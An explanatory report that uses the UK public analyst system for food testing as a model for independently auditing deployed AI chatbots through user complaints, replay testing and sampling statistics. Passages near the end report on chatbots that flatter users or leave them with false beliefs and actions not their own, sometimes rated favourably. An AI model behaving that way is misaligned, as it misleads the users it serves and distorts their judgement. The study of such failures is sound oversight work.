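# The UK public analyst system as a model for auditing deployed AI

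## How the UK public analyst system works, and how AI developers test their models

A public analyst is a qualified scientist whom a UK local council appoints to analyse food samples and certify the results. Parliament created the office in 1860 to deal with adulterated food and drink, and analysts now also check additives, contaminants, allergens and the accuracy of labels. Council officers, rather than analysts, choose what to test. They collect some samples from shops and factories under a yearly plan and others from customers who complain. The council decides what to do when a sample fails.

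Under the UK public analyst system, people who did not make a product test it after it has gone on sale. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) mostly test their own products, largely before release. AI has no known counterpart to the public analyst. Whether it should have one depends a good deal on whether independent testing of AI products already in use would find safety failures that the developers' tests miss. That in turn depends on how the two kinds of testing work.

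### The people involved

Under section 29 of the Food Safety Act 1990, an authorised officer may buy a sample of any food. An authorised officer is a council official, often in trading standards, with legal power to obtain samples. The officer may also take a sample without buying it if the food appears meant for sale or is on premises the officer has a right to enter. The power also covers ingredients, materials that touch food, and anything on those premises that the officer has reason to believe a court may need as evidence.

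Under section 30, the officer decides whether the sample needs analysis, examination or neither. "Analysis" means chemical testing by a public analyst, and "examination" means microbiological testing by a food examiner. The Food Standards Agency's *Post Implementation Review of the Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations* (2025) records one respondent's view that a public analyst has to know a large body of regulations, including labelling rules, while a food examiner compares results with a single set of guidelines. Public analysts must hold a specialist postgraduate qualification, the Mastership in Chemical Analysis, and their number is falling.

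Laboratory staff may do the testing under the analyst's direction, but the analyst signs the certificate, so one named person is accountable for the result. In court, the certificate is sufficient evidence of the facts in it unless the other side requires the analyst to appear as a witness.

The Government Chemist settles disputes about test results. The office has acted as referee since 1875 and receives its funding from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its annual review, the Government Chemist (2025) describes itself as an independent arbiter between regulators and businesses. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), which is responsible for food safety in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, writes the *Food Law Code of Practice (England)* (2025). The Secretary of State issues the Code, and councils must have regard to it. If a council ignores the Code, a business may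 succeed in challenging the council's decisions in court, and the FSA may direct the council to comply after consulting the Secretary of State. The FSA does some enforcement itself, for instance on raw cows' milk and wholesale wine, but leaves ordinary shop food to the councils.

### Two jars of the same sauce

Suppose a shop sells a cooking sauce whose label does not mention peanut. A customer with a peanut allergy eats some, has a reaction, and brings the half-empty jar to the council. In the same month an officer buys a jar of the same sauce under the year's sampling plan. (The procedure that follows is England's; Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar regulations.)

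The council has to assess, investigate and record the customer's complaint about the jar. Where a county and a district council share an area, they agree between themselves which of them handles allergens. An officer then considers whether the jar needs scientific investigation. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Practice Guidance (England)* (2025) suggests asking the public analyst or food examiner what form that investigation should take. This jar would go to the public analyst because the customer suspects it contains peanut, whereas a suspected case of food poisoning would go to a food examiner.

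The officer sends the jar to the laboratory as the customer handed it over. Officers never divide complaint samples, according to Business Companion's *Food sampling by authorised officers*, a guide for traders from the Chartered Trading Standards Institute. The officer must tell the shop about the submission, and may visit to take a further sample from the remaining stock. If the analyst finds peanut in the customer's jar, the certificate establishes what the jar contained when the laboratory tested it, but not how the peanut got there. A knife that had been in peanut butter would explain it just as well as a fault at the factory. Testing an unopened jar from the same shelf helps to distinguish between these explanations.

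Councils plan their food sampling months before an officer visits a shop. Derbyshire County Council's *Food and feed sampling policy* commits its trading standards service to agreeing any planned programme with the public analyst. The FSA recommends that councils consider, among other things, a firm's record of compliance, local complaints, how widely a product is distributed, and how much checking the manufacturer already does. An officer then obtains the food from a shop. If the council might use the result in a prosecution, the officer follows a statutory procedure that normally splits the sample into three parts, so that the business and a referee can each have one. The analyst tests the remaining part and sends back a certificate.

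For either jar, the council then decides how to respond. It can give a verbal warning, serve an improvement notice (an order to correct the problem within a set time), issue a letter of caution or a formal "simple caution", or prosecute. According to Business Companion, the choice depends on the severity of the offence, the steps the business took to avoid it, and how far the business cooperates. The shop may not be the right target, because a retailer that sells food as it arrived may be able to attribute the offence to the supplier or manufacturer. If the council suspects that the manufacturer is responsible, the Code requires it to pass on the result as soon as possible. The council also tells other councils with an interest, such as the one where the manufacturer is based.

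Sampling rarely leads to prosecution. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Sampling in Local Authorities* (2020), based on interviews with 17 food leads in councils and four scientific leads in laboratories, found only one council that had brought a prosecution prompted by sampling in the previous twelve months. Most preferred to advise the business and then sample again to check that the fault had been fixed. Planned work usually made up about three quarters of a council's sampling, sometimes as much as 90%, and several interviewees admitted that they could not follow up every complaint. These figures come from a small group chosen mostly for doing more sampling than other councils, so they probably make the national picture look better than it is.

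### Formal and informal samples, and the purchaser's own route

A sample is formal only if the officer follows the statutory procedure. West Devon Borough Council's *Sampling in Specific Situations* says that the council takes formal samples where an adverse result may lead to enforcement. It treats most monitoring samples as informal, including routine ones that officers may buy anonymously, along with any food that a complainant brings in. If a customer complains about a sauce and brings it in, that sauce is an informal sample, but the sauce an officer later takes from the shop's shelf can be a formal one.

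An informal sample still has some value as evidence. The FSA advises councils to protect the evidential value of complaint samples, for example when a manufacturer asks to borrow one for its own investigation. But the Government Chemist accepts only samples that have been formally taken and submitted under the relevant Acts, so it cannot act as referee in a dispute over the customer's jar. Informal samples are mainly useful for speed and coverage, because officers can check many products cheaply and keep the full procedure for the ones that look wrong.

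Section 30(2) of the Act also allows any purchaser, not only an officer, to submit food directly to the public analyst for the area where they bought it, or to a food examiner. The analyst may ask for a reasonable fee in advance, must test the food as soon as practicable, and must give the purchaser the same kind of certificate an officer would get. Unlike an officer, a private purchaser cannot take a comparison sample from the stockroom or serve a notice on anyone, and has to pay for the test. Still, a purchaser can have food tested even if the council takes no interest.

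For the most part, the officer chooses samples and enforces the law, while the analyst tests and certifies. This separation means that the officer cannot adjust a result and the analyst does not have to win a prosecution. Section 31 of the Act also allows regulations that bar an analyst with a conflict of interest from testing a particular sample. In practice, the division is less strict when sampling is being planned. One analyst interviewed by the FSA's researchers described searching the media for crop failures, recalls and other signs of where fraud might occur next, then suggesting surveys to councils. This seems sensible, since analysts know what their laboratories keep finding. The officer still makes the decision and signs for the purchase.

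### What an AI product contains

Most public discussion of AI safety is about models. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Few people use a model on its own rather than as part of a deployed system, which is the model together with everything the company adds to it. These additions include written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, filters that block certain requests or replies, tools such as web search, a memory of earlier conversations, and settings such as how much effort the model puts into an answer. Another company may then build its own app on top, with further instructions and filters. When such an app goes wrong, deciding who is responsible is much like deciding whether to pursue the shop or the sauce manufacturer.

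These surroundings change what the user gets. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September by the American AI company Anthropic, describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its additional safeguards stop it from carrying out certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Someone who asked both products the same question about a virus could get quite different replies, even though the underlying model is the same. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that modern AI systems rarely consist of one model working in isolation, and that a failure may come from the way the parts fit together, which a test of the model alone would miss.

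### How developers test

A developer-run evaluation is a test designed, run or controlled by the company that makes the model. Staff usually write or select a set of tasks, run the model on them, and have a grader (a person or another AI model) judge each output against a standard. They then report the share that passed or failed. Some evaluations measure ability, such as answering hard science questions or writing software. Others test for bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user or helping with a crime. The company publishes the results in a system card, a long document released alongside the model.

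Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, introduces its contents as "pre-deployment evaluations". Vadlamani and colleagues regard testing before deployment as the dominant pattern in the field. They attribute it partly to competition, because companies under pressure to release quickly concentrate on scoring well on existing benchmarks.

The developer also decides what to test and in which configuration. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported an automated assessment of "alignment", roughly whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The company found a low level of misbehaviour in Mythos 5, including deception and cooperation with misuse, and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar because the two share an underlying model. That is reasonable for traits that belong to the underlying model, but it is still an inference about Fable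 5, the version meant for general use. Anthropic does run tests for other purposes with safeguards on. *Claude Fable 5.2*, its page for the current version, reports performance scores from such runs unless a note states otherwise. A reader has to look closely to see which configuration applies to a given result.

Outsiders do take part in this process. The June system card credits the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, with contributing to one of its evaluations, and customers with early access ran their own tests on Fable 5. But Anthropic wrote the system card, and the customers' feedback appears in Anthropic's launch announcement. These outsiders also took part by invitation, whereas a food officer can buy a jar of sauce for testing without one.

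Developers' own tests are still valuable. They resemble a food manufacturer's quality control, which the UK system does not try to replace and which the FSA takes into account when deciding how much to sample each firm. Developers can also do things that no outsider can, such as inspecting the model's internal workings or testing it before anyone is exposed to it. Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by how much of the system they can see. A company's internal teams have full access, while external researchers and ordinary users can only type something in and read what comes out. Regulators and trusted third parties usually fall somewhere between. Vadlamani and colleagues add that outsiders often observe behaviour that controlled testing does not bring out. An AI version of the public analyst would have a regulator's official mandate but, at least when it bought its samples over the counter,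 no better view of the product than a customer has. Nobody seems to have tried that combination, so its value can only be inferred.

### Where the comparison becomes difficult

One analyst can check another's result because every spoonful from a well-stirred jar of sauce is much the same. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same question can get an acceptable answer one time and a harmful one the next. If one answer in a hundred breaks the standard and each attempt is independent, an analyst who repeats a complainant's question twenty times will see no failures about 82% of the time (0.99^20). A clean result would therefore be very weak evidence against the complaint.

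Something similar happens in food law, in microbiological testing rather than chemical analysis. The Food Standards Agency explains that officers need not divide samples for examination into three, because bacteria spread unevenly through food and no two samples are the same. Officers also don't keep a part for a later dispute, because the bacteria might die or multiply in storage. An AI system in use probably has more in common with food sent to the food examiner than with the sauce sent to the public analyst. Anyone borrowing from the UK system should expect to draw on both its microbiological and its chemical procedures.

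A deployed model can also change within days, whereas a jar bought on Monday is the same on Friday and its batch number connects it to others like it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. By 11 June the company had amended it, because the earlier text described an "initial version" of one group of safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic says the safeguard now passes such requests to a different model, from its Opus line. A tester who bought access on the day of release and returned at the end of the week could therefore have received answers from another model under the same product name. Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 by November. If a council took two months to process a complaint, its certificate might describe a product that was no longer on sale.

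The hardest difference may be that a chatbot's harm is often spread across many messages, whereas one spoonful of the sauce is enough to show peanut. A chatbot that gradually encourages a distressed person over several weeks may never produce one message that looks alarming by itself, and each reply depends on what came before it, including anything the system has stored about the user. An officer cannot buy that conversation in a shop, and a user who hands it over gives up more privacy than the sauce customer does. The FSA asks councils to set out how they will protect complainants' personal data, which for food is little more than a name, an address and perhaps a medical detail. A chatbot conversation is itself private, and an analyst has to read it to test it.

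## Turning user complaints into tests

When a customer brings suspect food to a Scottish council, an officer fills in a form before sending it to a laboratory. The model form in the Scottish Food Enforcement Liaison Committee's *Effective Food Sampling* (2011), a guide for councils, has spaces for the product code, when the customer bought and opened the food, who found the fault, who else saw it, and how the household handled the food in between. The officer also notes whether the shop or the manufacturer has had similar complaints, and seals the food in a numbered bag. The customer signs the food over to the council, says whether they would give evidence in court, and acknowledges that the council will not seek compensation for them.

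Many of these details help to show whether the food was contaminated at home, which is the main doubt about any opened packet. Testing an unopened jar of the sauce also helps, but a clean result doesn't rule out contamination at the factory, because the peanut may have reached only some of the jars.

Councils receive more complaints than they can pursue. The Scottish guide puts complaint samples in the highest of its three priority levels, but some officers interviewed by the Food Standards Agency in 2020 said that inspection targets took priority over complaints and that known problems, such as watered-down spirits, were not followed up. *Trading Standards resources and activities*, a survey by the consumer organisation Which? of all 187 trading standards services in Great Britain, found a similar problem across consumer law. Advice lines pass complaints to these services either as "referrals",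 which an officer might investigate, or as "notifications", which the service logs in case a pattern emerges. About half the services could say how many referrals they had investigated in 2023–24, and those services had investigated around a third. The figure is rough because services disagreed about what counts as investigating. The most common reason for dropping a referral was that it did not merit investigation, but 31% of services said they often or always lacked the staff hours.

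A similar office for AI would have to receive, record and sort complaints, reproduce the most important ones, and then test more widely to see how far each fault extends. No such office exists, so much of what follows adapts practice from food to AI.

### What an AI complaint has to contain

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can take a cold remedy along with paracetamol tablets. The chatbot says yes, although the remedy also contains paracetamol. The user reads the packet, realises the mistake and complains. A screenshot of the answer shows what went wrong, but a tester needs much more to find out whether the chatbot would make the same mistake again.

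| What the tester needs | Why it matters | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The full exchange | Each reply depends on the earlier messages | Ask the user to export it, or rebuild several versions from screenshots and memory |
| Date and time | The company may have changed the product since | Narrow it down from the device's history |
| Product and version | Free, paid and third-party apps may use different models and filters | Match the date to the company's release notes and test each candidate |
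| Settings and custom instructions | They can change the reply | Try the defaults, then the likeliest alternatives |
| Memory of earlier chats | Stored facts about the user may have shaped the answer | Test with an empty memory, then with plausible stored facts |
| Uploaded files | The error may come from the document | Make a similar file without the private details |
| Results from web searches and other tools | The chatbot may have repeated a bad web page | Look for an archived copy, and test with search on and off |

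When a tester has to rebuild a conversation, a failed test is more informative than a pass. Getting the same dangerous advice again is good support for the complaint, but a correct answer doesn't refute it, because something missing from the rebuilt version may have caused the original mistake. The record should therefore show which parts came from the user and which the tester supplied.

Some complaints will never contain enough detail to replay the conversation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect such complaints. It includes a hypothetical report about a chatbot that has spent two weeks telling the complainant's partner that they are a "chosen one". The complainant may never have seen the conversation, but an office could still log the report, look for similar ones, and run a long simulated conversation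 on the same theme.

### Which complaints to test

Medicine already has a small working example of AI complaint handling, although the product's own team runs it. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, an AI agent built into an electronic health record (EHR) system. Over about three months in late 2025, the team received 107 comments from clinicians, linked each one to an investigation record, and sorted the outcomes into six categories. Some comments led to a change in the software. For others, the team asked the clinician for more detail or explained that the product was working as designed. In the most worrying case, one patient's data turned up in another's. The team had no clear cause and opened a longer investigation.

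With 107 comments a team can look at everything. An office with many thousands would need rules, and the trading standards split between referrals and notifications is a reasonable place to start. The thresholds below are only illustrative:

- If a complaint alleges a risk to life, harm to a child or a leak of someone else's data, test it even if nobody else has reported the problem and it looks hard to reproduce.
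- If the alleged harm is moderate, test it once three unconnected people have reported something similar within a month.
- If the harm is minor but the complaint includes the whole exchange, run a quick replay anyway, because it costs very little.
- Log everything else, and look again when similar reports arrive.

The office has to rank complaints by severity before ease of reproduction. Otherwise it would spend its time on single bad answers, which are easy to replay, and neglect the harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

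### Reproducing the fault and widening the test

For the paracetamol complaint, the tester would open a new account on the same product and enter the user's exact messages many times, since a chatbot's answers vary. The new account serves the same purpose as the intact jar, because it separates the product from whatever the user had stored in it. A fault that appears only with the user's memory and settings is still a fault in the product, unlike peanut butter on the customer's knife, but it probably affects fewer people.

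The tester would then widen the test, just as an officer buys other batches from other shops. The tester would check whether the chatbot makes the same mistake with other cold remedies, with ibuprofen, or when the user is asking on behalf of a child. The same questions could be asked in Polish or Urdu, or in another company's app built on the same model. The developer can use the results to see what needs fixing, but not to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the tester chose questions close to a known failure.

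Testers can also use what they learn to guide later purchases. The Scottish Food Enforcement Liaison Committee counts customer complaints as one source for what it calls intelligence-led sampling, which should find a high rate of failures if the intelligence is good.

### Adding complaints together

A council that tests one jar at a time can miss a problem that only shows up across hundreds of complaints. Several people the Food Standards Agency interviewed said that test results helped them fix individual faults, but that hardly anyone analysed the results for patterns, partly for lack of staff and partly because each area had too few failures to study.

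Dai and colleagues centre their proposal, which they call aggregated individual reporting, on this kind of analysis. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it, and an administrator combines and interprets these reports over time. When the combined reports meet some condition, the administrator acts, for instance by investigating further or pressing for an update to be withdrawn.

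The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product (such as a hospital), or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. The developer knows exactly when it changed the product and can fix problems, but it can also ignore or hide what it finds. An outside body has little information about problems besides the reports, and has to rely on publicity or legal pressure to get them fixed. Dai and colleagues give the example of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which collected users' reports of YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. An AI public analyst would also be an outside body, and would face the same difficulty unless it had legal powers.

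The case for aggregation rests largely on a comparison between two American schemes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Outside researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing them together. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System exists to find side effects that people report unusually often, and it has found many. The two schemes differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that an office which only answers complaints one by one will waste much of the information in them.

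Existing AI incident databases serve a different purpose. They mostly collect news stories about any AI system. One entry, for example, covers the use of banned facial recognition software by police in New Orleans. That is useful information about the police, but readers can learn very little from it about how often the software is wrong.

Flaw disclosure is closer to what a public analyst would need. Someone who finds a fault reports it to those who can fix it, much as security researchers report software bugs. Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose such a scheme, with a legal and policy overview, a survey of current methods, a sample workflow and a worksheet for reporters. Dai and colleagues think that an aggregated scheme should probably borrow much of this process, but point out that flaw disclosure usually handles each report separately and doesn't require anyone to combine them. An AI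 complaints office would want both detailed individual reports and combined totals, because a structured worksheet makes the paracetamol mistake easier to reproduce, and a running count shows whether medical mistakes in general are becoming more common.

### Finding groups who complain more than expected

Complaint counts can also show who is being harmed. If under-18s have 10% of a chatbot's conversations but send 25% of the complaints, they may be suffering more harm or just be more willing to complain.

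*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this situation. The administrator picks a factor, perhaps two, and tests whether any group's share of the reports exceeds its share of users by more than that factor. An excess can show a higher risk of harm only if the administrator assumes a limit on how much more readily the group reports incidents. If under-18s send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful incident as the average user, and the two-and-a-half-fold excess is real, their risk of harm is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.25, or twice the average.

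Checking the figures every time a report arrives would normally produce a false alarm eventually. One version of the test avoids this by treating the evidence as a bet. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that new reports will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect no profit if the group's excess is no larger than the chosen factor. In that case, the gambler has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching £290. If the administrator flags a group only when its gambler reaches that amount, the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups is at most 10%, however often the administrator checks.

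Dai and colleagues applied the test to real American reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after COVID-19 vaccination. With the factor set at two, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. That is quick, but the researchers ran the test in hindsight and already knew to look for myocarditis.

Mortgages were a harder case. The researchers took about 183,000 refused applications from 2019, divided the applicants into 115 groups, and simulated different patterns of complaining. The betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to raise an alarm with a factor of 1.2, and about 4,600 to 16,400 with a factor of 1.8. In one simulation, where people in financial trouble were the most likely to complain, a faster but less rigorous version of the test flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal. The mathematics guarantees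 only that a group is over-represented among the complaints, and whether that reflects a higher true risk depends on who chooses to complain.

An outside office would also need to know each group's share of users. The government publishes such figures for vaccines, but probably only the developer has them for a chatbot.

### What doctors reported about AI scribes

The best evidence on complaints about an AI product in use comes from AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers one such product, made by Abridge, in a large American hospital system between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors could type a comment about any note in the app. The researchers converted each comment into numbers that represent its meaning, used a program to group similar comments, and read through the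 groups themselves.

The data covered 50,123 consultations by 470 physicians, but only 467 consultations (0.93%) had a written comment. The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety. Among the rest, the largest group (18.5%) concerned wrong medication names, wrong doses, or vague instructions for tapering a drug. Doctors also reported missing diagnoses, invented details, and statements attributed to the wrong person.

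These are serious faults in a product already in use with real patients, and comments from ordinary users were enough to reveal them. But the comments could not show how common the faults were. All 467 comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151. Sleep medicine accounted for 17.2% of the safety comments, apparently because a single sleep specialist complained a great deal. The researchers tried counting at most ten comments from each physician, but the sleep group remained. The other 415 physicians wrote no comments, and Dai and colleagues warn against reading this as approval, since a busy doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it.

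Automatic sorting also had problems. On the first attempt, the program labelled 148 of the 467 comments as noise, although they clearly included safety concerns. A complaints office that relied on such a program without checking the comments it rejected could lose almost a third of its evidence.

### When complaints double after an update

Suppose the chatbot that gave the paracetamol advice has a million conversations in the month before an update and another million in the month after. Users send 20 complaints about medical answers in the first month and 45 in the second. The update may have made the answers worse, or the increase may be due to chance.

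If nothing had changed, each of the 65 complaints would be equally likely to come in either month, like 65 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 45 or more coming in the second month is about 0.13%, or 0.26% if an equally large drop would also have counted as surprising, so chance is a poor explanation. The complaint rate rose by a factor of 2.25, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.8.

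Several things could weaken this conclusion. With only 200,000 conversations in each month, the same rates would give 4 complaints and then 9. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, at least 9 of those 13 complaints would fall in the second month about 13% of the time. The calculation also assumes that complaints are independent. If one user had sent 15 of the second month's 45 complaints, it would be better to count people, and a rise at least as large as from 20 people to 31 would happen by chance about 8% of the time. An office that compared a thousand combinations of product and topic every month should also expect one or two results as striking as the original each month, even if no product had changed.

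Even a real rise in complaints does not tell the office how many people the chatbot has misled. That depends on the share of affected users who complain, which nobody knows. If every complaint is genuine and concerns a different conversation, the estimates are:

| Share of affected users who complain | Affected conversations per million, before | Affected conversations per million, after |
|---|---|---|
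| 10% | 200 | 450 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 45,000 |

The estimates in each column differ by a factor of a hundred, and the complaints alone don't show which is right. The share of failed conversations that users report may also change between the two months. If it was 1% before the update and a newspaper article about the complaints office raised it to 2.25%, then 2,000 conversations per million went wrong in both months and the update didn't change the failure rate. The scribe figures don't provide the reporting share either, because 0.93% is the share of all consultations that drew a comment, and no one counted how many notes contained mistakes.

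The rise in complaints justifies a test. If the older version is still available, the tester can put the same medical questions to both versions and compare the answers, so the complainants' habits don't affect the result.

### Who complains and who stays silent

Publicity is the most obvious distortion in complaint data. Dai and colleagues observe that social media works best for exposing faults that are widespread and entertaining, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. A dull fault that affects few people may never attract attention. They propose a permanent reporting channel that does not depend on a complaint spreading. An office could also check whether complaints on other topics rose at the same time. If complaints about the chatbot's recipes doubled in the same week as those about its medical advice, press coverage would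 be a likelier cause than the update.

Other harms go unreported because the user cannot see them. The person who asked about paracetamol complained only because they read the packet. Someone refused a loan does not know how the lender treated similar applicants, so Dai and colleagues want to pool individual reports and compare groups. Accepting complaints from patients, relatives and others who did not use the product also helps, because they may notice the damage. To find mistakes that nobody notices, the office has to test products without waiting for a complaint.

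People may also like the behaviour that harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, as when a chatbot confirms that someone is the victim of a conspiracy, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. An office that looked only at conversations with a thumbs-down would tend to miss them.

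Experiments support this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective chatbot 3.66 for respect on average, and the most flattering one 4.47. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects posts by ChatGPT users, some of whom were grateful for the support, while others lost confidence in their own work when they realised the praise was empty.

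The best remedy here is probably to have a grader judge conversations against a written standard, whatever the user thought of them at the time. Late complaints also deserve consideration. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Finally, a group may flood the office with complaints because it dislikes the company or wants to damage a competitor. Dai and colleagues compare this to review bombing, where crowds post hostile reviews of a film or game, and suggest that administrators could verify a subset of the reports. Counting people instead of messages and checking for copied wording would also help, but a strict cap on complaints might silence a support group whose members have all noticed the same real fault. These campaigns are less of a threat to an office that tests before it acts, because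 a thousand copies of the paracetamol complaint would lead to only one set of tests. If the chatbot kept answering correctly in a faithful replay, the campaign would achieve very little.

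## Planning routine samples and deciding how many to take

Users don't complain about faults they cannot see or faults they like, so councils also test food that nobody has complained about. In the UK, officers choose these routine samples by following a plan that mostly targets food they expect to fail, rather than by picking at random.

In 2020, council food leads told the Food Standards Agency that roughly three quarters of their sampling was planned. This included national and regional surveys, regular checks on high-risk businesses, and local surveys that followed up the previous year's results or a tip from a neighbouring council. Many interviewees said that sampling used to be more random, and that they now preferred to target it because money and staff were short. Some abandoned a survey partway through the year if it was finding nothing.

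Targeting catches more bad products for the money, but it makes the failure rate hard to interpret. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* covers tests that councils arranged on toys, cosmetics, electrical goods and other products between April 2024 and March 2025. Of the 583 products tested, 464 (80%) failed. Officers typically chose items that had already raised safety concerns, and the Office, which regulates product safety nationally, warns readers not to use the figures to estimate national compliance.

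### Why a 72% pass rate is not the state of British food

For its 2025/26 retail survey, the Food Standards Agency chose types of food based on intelligence and market trends, then gave five official laboratories a plan of what to buy and what to test for. Between July and October 2025, the laboratories bought 845 products in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without telling the sellers. About 40% came from large retailers and 60% from smaller businesses, and 18% were bought online. To spread the samples out, buyers could take no more than two from the same business in any one council area. Public analysts assessed 800 of the products against food law and guidance, and the other 45 were oat products bought for research.

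The analysts found 572 of the 800 samples satisfactory, or 72%. Results varied widely by food. All 40 samples of ground cumin passed, but 20 of the 40 samples sold as goat were entirely sheep. Of 45 Dubai-style chocolates, a fashionable pistachio-filled sweet, 44 failed at least one check. Some failures were much more serious than others. Eighteen chocolates contained undeclared peanut or sesame, while 12 failed on labelling alone.

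The 72% pass rate depends as much on which foods the FSA chose to sample as on the food itself. The FSA bought about 40 samples of most foods, so ashwagandha, a herbal supplement that failed 34 times out of 40, counts for as much as fresh chicken, which failed once. If the FSA had left out ashwagandha and the Dubai-style chocolate, 565 of the remaining 715 products would have passed, raising the rate to 79% without any change in what British shops sell. The FSA says that the rates do not reflect the UK market, because it concentrated on foods it considered riskier based on intelligence.

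The survey is more useful for identifying problems to act on. The laboratories sent the FSA a report on every failure, and had to notify it within 24 hours if a result pointed to a serious health risk or possible food crime.

### Random and suspicion-led sampling side by side

European authorities use both random and targeted sampling for pesticides, which allows a rough comparison. *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* (Medina Pastor, Carrasco Cabrera et al., 2026) gives results for three programmes. A random programme covers widely eaten foods, aims for at least 683 samples of each, and returns to the same foods every three years. In 2024, 1.2% of its 9,842 samples broke the legal limits. National programmes concentrate on products that are likely to contain residues or have broken the limits before. They found 1.8% of 86,449 samples non-compliant, or 1.9% after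 excluding the random samples counted in that total. Extra checks on suspect imports found 3.6% of 39,433 samples non-compliant.

Sampling on suspicion appears to triple the failure rate, but much of the gap probably comes from where the food was grown. In the random programme, 2.6% of samples from outside the participating countries failed, compared with 0.8% of those from inside. The 3.6% failure rate in the import checks is only modestly higher than that 2.6%. The foods also differed, so the benefit of targeting can't be calculated precisely from these figures.

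The European system records why an inspector took each sample. *Reporting data on pesticide residues in food and feed*, a guide to the 2018 data, lists separate codes for random samples, samples aimed at products from countries with a poor record, and samples that follow up a particular suspicion. Even so, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) used to count import checks among the national results. According to EFSA's *Pesticide residues in food*, the 2024 figures are the first to separate them clearly. An AI testing office should probably code every test in a similar way from its first day, because nobody can pick out the random results later if the records do not identify them.

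### How many tests it takes to find a failure

The number of tests an office needs depends on how rare the failure is. If a share *p* of items fail, a randomly chosen item has a chance of 1 − *p* of passing. The chance that *n* independently chosen items all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*Research to explore the current and historic trends in food sampling* (Wright, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2014), a study for the FSA, applies this formula to food. If 1% of items fail, 10 tests have about a 10% chance of finding a failure, and 50 tests have about a 40% chance. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance, which is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For rare failures, this is very close to 3 ÷ *p*.

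| True failure rate | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Food surveys seldom reach the lower rows of this table. Wright and colleagues looked at UK results for 2012 and found that there were enough tests to detect rare faults in food as a whole, but too few to do so for many individual foods. About 9% of tests for substitution (a different ingredient in place of the one on the label) found a problem, but laboratories had tested cheese for it only four times. If substitution was as common in cheese as the average, four tests had a 31% chance of finding a case.

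The formula also shows how little a clean result proves. If *n* tests find no failures, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 3 ÷ *n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Even if the FSA's 40 packets of cumin had been a random sample, the absence of failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. A council that stops a survey after 20 clean samples can rule out only rates above about 14%.

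Even if a sample of 1,000 conversations with a chatbot contains no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the product handled 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would mean up to 300,000 failures a day.

### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

One failure in 300 random tests proves that the fault exists but gives very little information about how common it is. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%, so the highest plausible rate is roughly 200 times the lowest.

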